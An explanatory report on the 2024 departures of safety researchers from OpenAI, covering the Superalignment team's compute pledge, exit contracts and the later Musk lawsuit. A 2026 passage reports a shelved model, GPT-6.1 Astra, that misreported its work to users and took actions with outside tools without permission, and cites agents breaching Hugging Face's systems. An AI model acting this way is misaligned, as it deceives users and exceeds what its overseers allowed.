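# The 2024 departures of safety-minded staff from OpenAI and their parting statements

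## Who left OpenAI in 2024 and from which teams

At least ten people known for work on the long-term risks of AI left OpenAI in 2024. The company also disbanded two of the teams they had worked on, Superalignment in May and AGI Readiness in October. Most of the ten spoke publicly about leaving, in statements that ranged from open accusation to a warm farewell with no complaint.

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some researchers fear that such systems could escape human control, and *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that OpenAI had employed many people to work on that problem since its founding. Others in the field, among them Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the fear was overhyped and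 AGI was still decades away.

### What the teams did

Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the ten, thought this research was lagging behind gains in the systems' intelligence, according to a New Yorker extract in RealClearBooks' *Two Paths for A.I* (2025).

The Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023, worked on how to control AI much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. People cannot directly check the work of a system that outperforms them, and William Saunders, a researcher on the team, described some attempts to get around this in a post on the forum LessWrong, as William S. He helped develop a technique in which one language model critiques another's output so that mistakes are easier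 to spot. He then used language models to explain the features inside a language model, and later managed four people whose work led to an open-source tool for inspecting such features.

Miles Brundage headed AGI Readiness, a policy group, and had earlier run OpenAI's Policy Research team. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he credited the two teams with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous faults, and with driving the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests. By 2024 he was advising executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could handle increasingly powerful AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked closely with him, covered tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility of digital sentience. She said in court in 2026 that the team had worried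 particularly about "concentrations of power" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Lilian Weng's team, Safety Systems, had the more immediate job of building safeguards for OpenAI's models. OpenAI kept this team. Its work overlaps with the long-term research, since, as Goldman noted, some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or giving bioweapon instructions came from people working on AGI safety.

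### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, a board member, had helped bring about the firing. Within days, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologised publicly. Altman returned on 22 November, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats. Toner (2023) wrote on resigning that the decision had concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and had not been motivated by a wish to slow OpenAI's work. After a review, a law firm concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

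Several of the people who left later linked their doubts to this period. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his concerns were older and that the crisis "sort of sealed the deal". Richard Ngo, who resigned almost exactly a year after the crisis, wrote of unanswered questions about "the events of the last twelve months". Campbell, who left the same month as Ngo, said she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last ~year". Neither phrase mentions the firing itself. Campbell had signed the letter for Altman's return, and she later told a jury that she did so because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

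### The ten departures

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Date in 2024 | How the job ended | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment; managed a team of four | 15 February | Resigned | METR, which evaluates AI models; has since left |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | April, from press reports | Fired, reportedly for leaking | Later founded an investment firm |
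| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Resigned | Later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | Announced 14 May | Resigned | Founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-head of Superalignment | Announced 14 May; last day 16 May | Resigned | Anthropic, a rival AI company |
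| Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher under Brundage | Gave notice 14 May; announced 22 May | Resigned | Not established |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Announced 23 October; last day 25 October | Resigned | Planned to start or join an AI policy nonprofit |
| Lilian Weng | Vice-president of research and safety | Last day 15 November | Resigned | Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up; back to OpenAI in July 2026 |
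| Richard Ngo | AI governance researcher under Brundage | Announced 13 November | Resigned | Planned mostly independent research |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher, AGI Readiness | Late November | Resigned | Planned a break |

The dates come from the departing staff's own statements where possible. Saunders gave his in the LessWrong post. Leike wrote "I resigned" on 14 May, the day of Sutskever's announcement, as Fortune (2024) reported, and posted on 17 May that the previous day had been his last. The Mainstream quotes Krueger as having given notice on 14 May, but her date is easy to get wrong because she didn't post her public thread until eight days later. Brundage wrote that he would stay until "this Friday", which can be dated to 25 October from Meyer (2024), *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Ngo sent his message on a Wednesday, three weeks after Brundage's.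 Aschenbrenner's entry has the weakest support because it relies on press accounts of his dismissal, and he disputes the grounds for it.

The table also omits five safety-focused staff who left, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*: Pavel Izmailov, Collin Burns, Carroll Wainwright, Ryan Lowe and Cullen O'Keefe.

### What makes a departure "safety-minded"

All ten can be called safety-minded because of their work, but perhaps only half gave safety as their reason for leaving.

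Lilian Weng held the most senior job with "safety" in its title, and news reports in November 2024 routinely added her to the list of safety departures. AI News' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes* quotes her farewell post, in which she said that after seven years she felt "ready to reset and explore something new". She was proud of her team and had "extremely high confidence" that it would go on thriving. The quoted passages contain no complaint about safety or anything else. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that she then joined Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati.

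Her later career also suggests that she did not leave OpenAI in protest. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she stepped down from the start-up in July 2026, citing stress and illness, and that OpenAI confirmed her return a day later. Her new subject is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Her return is not proof, since people do go back to employers they once had doubts about, but nothing she said in her farewell supports counting her exit as a protest.

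Sutskever left with a statement of confidence that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". In the same week Leike, who had run a team with him, accused the company of neglecting safety. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, so he did not resign in protest. Saunders at first gave no reason for leaving, but his silence is poor evidence that he was content, because OpenAI's exit contracts at the time forbade leavers to criticise the company. In August 2024 he and Kokotajlo wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener that OpenAI's objections to Wiener's AI safety bill "do not seem in good faith".

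Kokotajlo, Leike, Krueger, Ngo and Campbell all expressed some concern about the company when they left. Brundage wrote that no leading AI lab was ready for AGI, but said he was leaving mainly because he wanted independence. The critics had different kinds of concerns. Krueger's included accountability, transparency and effects on "inequality, rights, and the environment", according to Business Insider. These go well beyond the long-term risks that the label "safety-minded" usually implies. Ngo said there was "no single main driver" for his departure, according to Data Center Dynamics.

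The table should therefore include people based on the work they did, which can be checked without guessing at their motives. Ten safety people left, but it is not true that all ten left over safety.

### How many left, and whether that was unusual

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024, four months after quitting, that only about 16 of about 30 staff who had been working on AGI safety remained at the company. That means about 14, or 47 per cent, had left. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman's article names eight recent leavers: the co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Adding Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner makes thirteen, which is close to the estimate, though the article has no full list to check it against.

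Kokotajlo's figure is a former insider's estimate. He did not define who counted as working on AGI safety or give a starting date more exact than 2024. The estimate leaves out new hires and internal moves, although he acknowledged that some former Superalignment staff had gone to other teams where they could do similar work. It also predates the departures of Brundage, Weng, Ngo and Campbell.

Kokotajlo said the exits had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Krueger made her decision independently and resigned a few hours before hearing about Sutskever's and Leike's departures. Later exits were less separate. Campbell gave Brundage's departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team as reasons for her own, so one exit could lead to another without anyone planning it. Kokotajlo also suspected that most of the others shared his view that OpenAI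 was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, though he could not speak for all of them.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial, but did not address the number. Altman explained the departures in a January 2025 blog post, writing that teams tend to turn over as they scale, "and OpenAI scales really fast." He added that start-ups usually lose many people at each new level of size, and that interests diverge.

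In September 2024 Murati, the chief research officer Bob McGrew and the research vice-president Barret Zoph all left, and none of them worked primarily on safety. Two years later, turnover had spread across the industry. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) counted four co-founders who had left Thinking Machines within a year and described prominent losses at Google and Meta, with money, computing power and influence among the motives.

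Turnover across OpenAI does not show that safety staff left at the same rate as other staff, however. Deciding between Altman's reading and Kokotajlo's would require the number of AGI safety researchers at OpenAI at the start of 2024, their monthly departures and hires, and the same figures for OpenAI researchers of similar seniority and length of service who worked on other things. Growth would be a sufficient explanation if both groups shrank at about the same pace, but not if the safety group shrank much faster. In that case, a comparison with safety researchers at rival labs would help show whether the cause lay in OpenAI or in strong demand for their skills. OpenAI holds the figures for its own staff but does not appear to have published them, so the turnover argument is plausible but untested. The argument also explains less about the two disbanded teams, because closing a team is a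 management decision. Campbell testified that about half of her team left OpenAI rather than take another job there.

Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at the company. His total covers guardrails, model policy and misuse investigations as well as preparedness for severe risks, so comparing it with Kokotajlo's figure of 16 does not show that staffing recovered.

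### The lawsuit and the other evidence

Kolter and Campbell testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. Musk, who had put in $38 million in the early years, claimed that the defendants had betrayed a charitable mission and enriched themselves by turning to profit. He also sought Altman's removal from the leadership (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that the suit was meant to help Musk's AI company, xAI.

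The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict rested on the deadline for suing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether its attention to safety had declined.

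The testimony is still useful because witnesses gave it under oath and were cross-examined, but they were not neutral. Musk's lawyers called Campbell, and OpenAI's called Kolter, who said that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety. Campbell had already taken a side in April 2025, when she, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Ngo and Saunders were among twelve former employees who asked to file a brief in the case. The judge refused, partly because the brief made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions the court was considering at the time. Financial interests did not always match the side a person took. Markov, another of the twelve, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose if Musk won. Josh Achiam, who testified for OpenAI, put his stake at more than $50 million.

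The parting statements were made closer to the events, and they are the best evidence of what each person was willing to say in public, though exit contracts may have limited what the earliest leavers could say. Several of the most specific claims about computing power and trust in Altman come from unnamed insiders who spoke to reporters in May 2024. These insiders may have known more than the people who spoke openly, but readers cannot judge their positions or motives, so their claims need support from documents or a named source.

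## Safety culture and computing power: the end of the Superalignment team

On 17 May 2024, three days after resigning, Jan Leike gave his reasons in a thread on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for "quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He thought the company was putting too little effort into preparing for its next models. His team had been "struggling for compute", the processing power needed to train, run and study AI models. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a line that Fortune (2024) put at the top of its report.

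### What can be checked in Leike's thread

The complaint about compute is the easiest to check, because OpenAI keeps budgets and had made a public promise about the team's share. Leike also limited the complaint to "the past few months," when he wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had "sometimes" been short of compute.

Nobody seriously doubts that Leike disagreed with the leadership. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him in their reply and did not dispute it. Who was right is a matter of judgement, as is his complaint about preparation. An outsider with access could count the people and machines that OpenAI assigned to future risks, but whether there were too few depends on how soon AGI will arrive. Leike thought the company was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious" about AGI, but someone who expected AGI to take decades could accept his description of OpenAI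 and still think its preparation was adequate.

Leike's best-known sentence, the remark about "shiny products", mixes fact and judgement. Safety culture is the habits, priorities and procedures that decide how much weight an organisation gives to safety in its daily choices. Procedures leave evidence, such as a skipped test or a launch date that a manager refused to move, but habits and priorities are harder to document. Leike's sentence gives no example of any of these. He was well placed to know because he had run the alignment work, but he had also led a team that lost arguments over resources.

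In her statement of 22 May, Gretchen Krueger called for OpenAI to improve its decision-making, accountability, transparency and enforcement of its own policies. The statement is sometimes read as repeating Leike's, but its subject is different. A company could give its alignment researchers all the chips they asked for and still do badly in each of these areas, and it could also have exemplary decision-making procedures and use them to put products first. Her complaint about policy enforcement could in principle be checked by comparing OpenAI's written rules with what it did, but this would require internal records.

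### The 20 per cent pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment*, by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. In it, the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, its term for AI much smarter than people. Leike tweeted that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

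The pledge covered 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it did not grow as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI doubled its compute, the promised amount would be only 10 per cent of the new total. Later accounts often shortened the pledge and made it sound bigger. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) described it as 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources, promised to the team.

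It is less clear who was supposed to receive the compute. In the opening lines of its announcement, OpenAI introduced the team and then promised the compute to "this effort". Further down, it promised the compute to the problem as a whole, called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under that later wording, alignment work elsewhere in the company could count towards the 20 per cent.

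OpenAI also never told the team how it would spread the computing power over the four years, according to a source quoted by Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

These schedules differ a great deal. To illustrate the arithmetic, the table uses an invented figure of 100 units for the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The last column gives ten twelfths of the first year's amount, because the team lasted about ten months.

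| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Due in the team's ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | about 17 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| Most in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | about 2 |

The pledge is an ongoing share of the machines under the "a fifth every year" schedule. The other two schedules make it a single total of 20 units, to be used by July 2027.

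Suppose OpenAI's records showed that the team had used 3 units by May 2024, far less than 20 per cent of 100. That would clearly break a promise of a fifth every year and fall slightly short of an even split, but it would be more than the team was due if most of the compute was to come in the last year. A finding of "far less than 20 per cent", with no number attached, would therefore show a broken promise only under the most generous schedule, a fifth every year. Even if the team had received every unit due under an even split, it would have had about 4 per cent of the total when it closed, and its members could truthfully say they never came close to 20.

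Leaving most of the compute to the end fits the research plan. OpenAI wanted first to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then to use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work, so it would need the most compute after that system existed. OpenAI did not offer Kahn this defence or respond to the request for comment. Whichever schedule OpenAI intended, it can fairly be criticised if nobody had agreed how to calculate the 20 per cent, because the team then had no definite figure to cite when managers turned down its requests.

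### What the team received

Kahn's article in Fortune is the main account of the compute shortage. Its sources are half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the equity that OpenAI's exit contracts put at risk. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

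According to these sources, the team got its compute from the regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers can request "flex" compute, which is extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. Leadership routinely refused Superalignment's flex requests, the sources said. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

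The sources disagreed about when the compute shortages began. Five said that access got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after it, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. The sixth said that the shortages had been there from the start. If the five are right, the team may have suffered because of Sutskever's part in the firing or because it no longer had an advocate. If the sixth is right, office politics is a weaker explanation, and OpenAI was already falling short of its pledge while Sutskever was still in favour.

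The six people's accounts of the team are not six independent checks, because they may all have relied on the same internal figures or on what their managers told them. Leike's thread, posted under his own name, supports their account of the shortage but not of its size, because he did not mention the 20 per cent. There is also no comparison with other teams. GPUs may have been scarce throughout OpenAI, in which case a refusal would not by itself show that managers cared less about alignment. But reserving compute in advance is useful because it protects a project when chips are scarce. OpenAI's quarterly allocations and flex decisions for those ten months would settle most of these questions.

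Despite the shortage, the team released a paper in December 2023 on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas.

### How OpenAI closed the team

About 25 people remained on the team when its leaders resigned. Kahn reported that OpenAI then told them it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Salib wrote that OpenAI dissolved the team "almost instantly" once Sutskever and Leike had gone. But the news agency AFP, citing the company, reported on 17 May that the dissolution had begun weeks earlier.

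Both accounts could be true if OpenAI moved people out gradually and made a formal announcement at the end. The order still matters, because losing both heads of a team in one day is an ordinary reason to reorganise it. If the dissolution was already under way, the resignations cannot have caused it, and the leaders may have been reacting to it. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had not helped direct the team since November, so Leike had in practice been running it alone for about half a year. Neither account includes the date OpenAI decided to dissolve the team.

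Salib concluded from these events that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He argued that OpenAI had the best AI systems to study, excellent colleagues and immense resources, so a researcher who believed the danger was real would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned safety work. He rejected the alternative explanation that the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant. Leike and Sutskever, he reasoned, were talented enough to move to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

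The argument explains why people should take Leike's resignation seriously, but it goes too far. It includes Sutskever among the alarmed, although his farewell expressed confidence in the company. It also depends on nowhere else being nearly as good for safety research, but Leike soon joined Anthropic. A researcher might leave because a rival offers more compute and friendlier management. That would show that OpenAI gave safety less support than he wanted, but not that it had abandoned safety.

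### OpenAI's reply

Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a joint post on X, writing that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as each new model raised the stakes. They called for "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development, and less on theoretical approaches to making future models safe.

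The passages Kahn quotes do not address the refused requests or the 20 per cent, but they do answer Leike on priorities by setting out another view of how to make AI safe. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, and its faults show up in tests or early use, engineers can fix them and apply what they learn to the next model. On this view, a separate team thinking about much smarter systems may be less useful than people testing the system OpenAI is about to release.

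The argument's weak point is its assumption that lessons from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones. OpenAI itself had given a reason to doubt this in 2023, when it wrote that its alignment techniques relied on human supervision and would "not scale to superintelligence". But the same announcement also said that researchers could use existing models to study many of the problems, so the company's 2024 position was not a complete reversal. Leike and OpenAI disagreed about how much work to do before the dangerous systems exist, with Leike wanting more.

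OpenAI later expanded on its position in a post called "How we think about safety and alignment". Fortune (2025) reported that the post described progress towards AGI as continuous rather than sudden, and praised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and learning from their use. Miles Brundage objected that the company was moving towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

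The company also replied that alignment work would continue across its research teams. Researchers who sit with the people building a model may learn about it earlier and have more say in its design, but they also answer to managers with other goals. Closing the team did not formally cancel the 20 per cent pledge, which was for work on the alignment problem. But once that work has no budget of its own, it becomes harder to tell whether OpenAI is keeping the pledge.

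In late May 2024 OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee. Its members were Altman and three other directors: board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They had 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI would then publish an update on the recommendations it adopted. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, called the committee a new team "with the same charge" as the old one. That is misleading because the committee reviewed decisions and could not replace Superalignment's research.

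Morris had better grounds for suggesting that Altman's role would attract scrutiny. Leike had complained about the leadership's priorities, and Altman, the chief executive, now sat on the committee that would judge how well the company handled safety. In September 2024, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, the outside researcher on the board, became its chair. OpenAI said that the committee could delay a model's release until it was satisfied about safety.

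### The culture complaint in 2026

Two events within a week in the autumn of 2026 provide conflicting evidence about Leike's complaint, though neither can prove what OpenAI was like in 2024.

On 28 September OpenAI dropped its plan to release the GPT-6.1 Astra model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The company confirmed the decision, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

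OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra is good evidence against the idea that the company always puts products first. Astra was better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help and was nearly ready, but OpenAI held it back because of alignment tests. Zeff called this a rare case for any major developer. OpenAI may have given up little, though, because it expected its future models to be more capable still and planned to concentrate on making those safer. The decision was also partly in its commercial interest, since Astra misreported its work and exceeded its instructions, which few businesses want in an agent.

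On 3 October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He had helped draft its preparedness framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

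Robinson criticized iterative deployment, the approach OpenAI had defended since 2024. He argued that a company that finds problems by running into them will inevitably have occasional failures, and that these get bigger as its systems become more powerful. According to a Ukrainian report, *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026), he cited a recent case in which OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that a single human mistake could not lead to disaster. "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

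The comparison is open to question. Engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how an advanced AI model can, and Robinson warned that capabilities were advancing faster than the understanding of alignment. Aviation also learned many of its rules from crashes. But an aircraft must pass demanding tests before it carries passengers, and Robinson's point about the growing size of failures does not depend on the comparison.

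According to Reuters, OpenAI replied that it made sure its models did not become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. Astra, shelved five days earlier, was an example of this. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, using more outside testers and improving live monitoring.

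Robinson, like Leike, thought that the pace of launches was crowding out care. But he wrote that his colleagues were smart people who "try to make good choices", and he saw much the same culture across Silicon Valley, whereas Leike objected to the priorities of OpenAI's leadership. Robinson joined in about the spring of 2023 and was at the company throughout the Superalignment team's existence, so he was not a newcomer, although the failures he cites happened long after the team had gone.

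Staff turnover also makes it harder to connect 2024 with 2026, because the people who stopped Astra were mostly not the people Leike had argued with or worked beside. When Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI "is pretty much always leaving". Its list of departures includes Leike, Brundage and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, though their jobs were quite different. A closer test of Leike's complaint would be a model that customers were eager to buy and that failed only on a risk they would never notice.

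## Trust in the leadership and the freedom to criticise it

Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders did not trust OpenAI to make the right decisions once AGI was close. OpenAI could in principle have met Leike's complaints with more chips and stricter launch procedures, but those would not have fixed this lack of trust.

Running a skipped safety test will satisfy someone who objected to the omission, but someone who distrusts the leadership will still wonder whether the company would run it if a rival were a week from launching. This worry is largely a prediction, so nobody can confirm it in advance. The best evidence is how the same leaders have behaved when a promise was hard to keep or a critic was inconvenient.

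Altman said in 2023 that nobody should trust any one person at OpenAI. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he told Bloomberg, according to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). The board fired him that November but could not keep him out. Anyone who had counted on the board as a check then had to rely more on Altman's own judgement.

### Why Kokotajlo and Saunders lost confidence

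In one line of his LessWrong profile, Kokotajlo explains that he left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to "behave responsibly" once AGI was near. He mentions no incident or individual there. His stated concern is about OpenAI's future behavior, so he could have left even if he thought its 2024 products were safe enough.

Saunders took longer to explain himself. When he announced his resignation online as William_S, another user asked why he had posted, and he replied "No comment." Readers guessed that a contract prevented him from saying more.

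William Saunders explained why he had left OpenAI at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 17 September 2024. He wrote that he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, and he doubted that OpenAI would be ready.

He testified, for example, that for long periods weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. The security claim is more useful because OpenAI's records could confirm or refute it.

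The words "by themselves" matter in Saunders's statement because he thought the pressure to move fast affected the whole industry. He asked for outside testing before and after a model's release, an independent oversight body and legal protection for whistleblowers. Replacing Altman as chief executive would not have resolved his complaint, though it might have satisfied the critics who distrusted Altman personally.

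### How the exit contracts worked

Kokotajlo and Saunders both left while OpenAI was still using exit contracts that punished criticism. OpenAI's staff often received most of their expected pay as equity. Once equity has vested, employees normally treat it as theirs, like salary already in the bank. OpenAI's documents made it conditional on what the employee did when leaving. Piper's two reports, the second of which Vox published with copies of the documents, show how this worked:

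1. OpenAI sent the leaver a set of termination papers to sign. The separation letter allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Piper reviewed the papers expired after seven.
2. The agreement included a non-disparagement clause, which forbade the leaver to criticise OpenAI for life.
3. A secrecy clause covered the agreement itself, so that even admitting it existed would break it.
4. A leaver who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all vested equity. This was often worth millions of dollars.

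One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed the threat and told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets people sell their shares. Since OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, someone shut out of every tender offer would have little prospect of turning their equity into money.

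Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, and companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets, but threatening to take back vested equity is much less common. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that such a threat was "egregious and unusual". The secrecy clause made things worse because outsiders could not know that a former employee might be staying silent to keep their equity.

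Kokotajlo refused to sign. In a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c, who wanted to raise money to compensate him, he estimated that the equity he stood to lose made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. OpenAI later changed its policy and he kept the equity, but he could not have known that when he refused.

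### What Altman knew

Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024, the same day as Leike's thread. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

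Altman apologised the next day. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and repeated that OpenAI had never used it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

Piper's second report, on 22 May, made the apology harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter warning that departing employees must sign a release to keep their equity. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. The documents let OpenAI cancel the vested equity of a departing employee who did not sign a release within 60 days, reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero, and decide who could sell in a tender offer. Piper asked how the documents could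 have included these clauses without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the terms 13 months before he apologised for them. It does not prove that he lied, because a chief executive can sign a long document without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in an April 2025 court declaration and said he had lied directly to employees about his knowledge of the practice and his part in it, Fortune reported. Drafts and emails between Altman and the lawyers who wrote the clauses would be better evidence than either man's word.

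The claim that OpenAI never enforced the provision may well be true, but that does little to excuse it, because a company never has to carry out a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it. According to Vox, most of the former employees had signed.

OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week of the first report. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). It also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

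After the withdrawal, confidentiality obligations remained, and the company had not promised to let its critics into tender offers. It told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not address what they had signed or said. In a July letter, five senators asked OpenAI to give up the power to block sales as a penalty (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). OpenAI replied on 31 July that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, according to a later letter from Senator Warren's office (2024). That was broader than the May announcement, which had kept the exception for mutual clauses.

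### Sutskever's farewell and his testimony

A warm farewell written before late May 2024 is weak evidence of contentment, as is Saunders's silence, because an unhappy departing employee could have had millions of dollars at stake. Open criticism from the same period is stronger evidence of discontent, because the critic was taking a risk. Lilian Weng's friendly farewell in November 2024 is also stronger evidence of contentment than an earlier one would be, though a departing employee with unsold shares might still prefer to stay on good terms with the company.

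In his farewell statement of 14 May 2024, Ilya Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI and called its trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". Fortune took the statement to suggest that he was leaving for a personal project and not over safety.

Two years later, Sutskever testified in the Musk lawsuit. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had spent about a year before the November 2023 firing gathering evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". At the board's request, he had put it in a document, which he said in an earlier deposition was 52 pages long. He had also discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, "for a long time". He told the court that behaviour like Altman's did not help a company reach "any grand goal", and he counted safe AGI among such goals.

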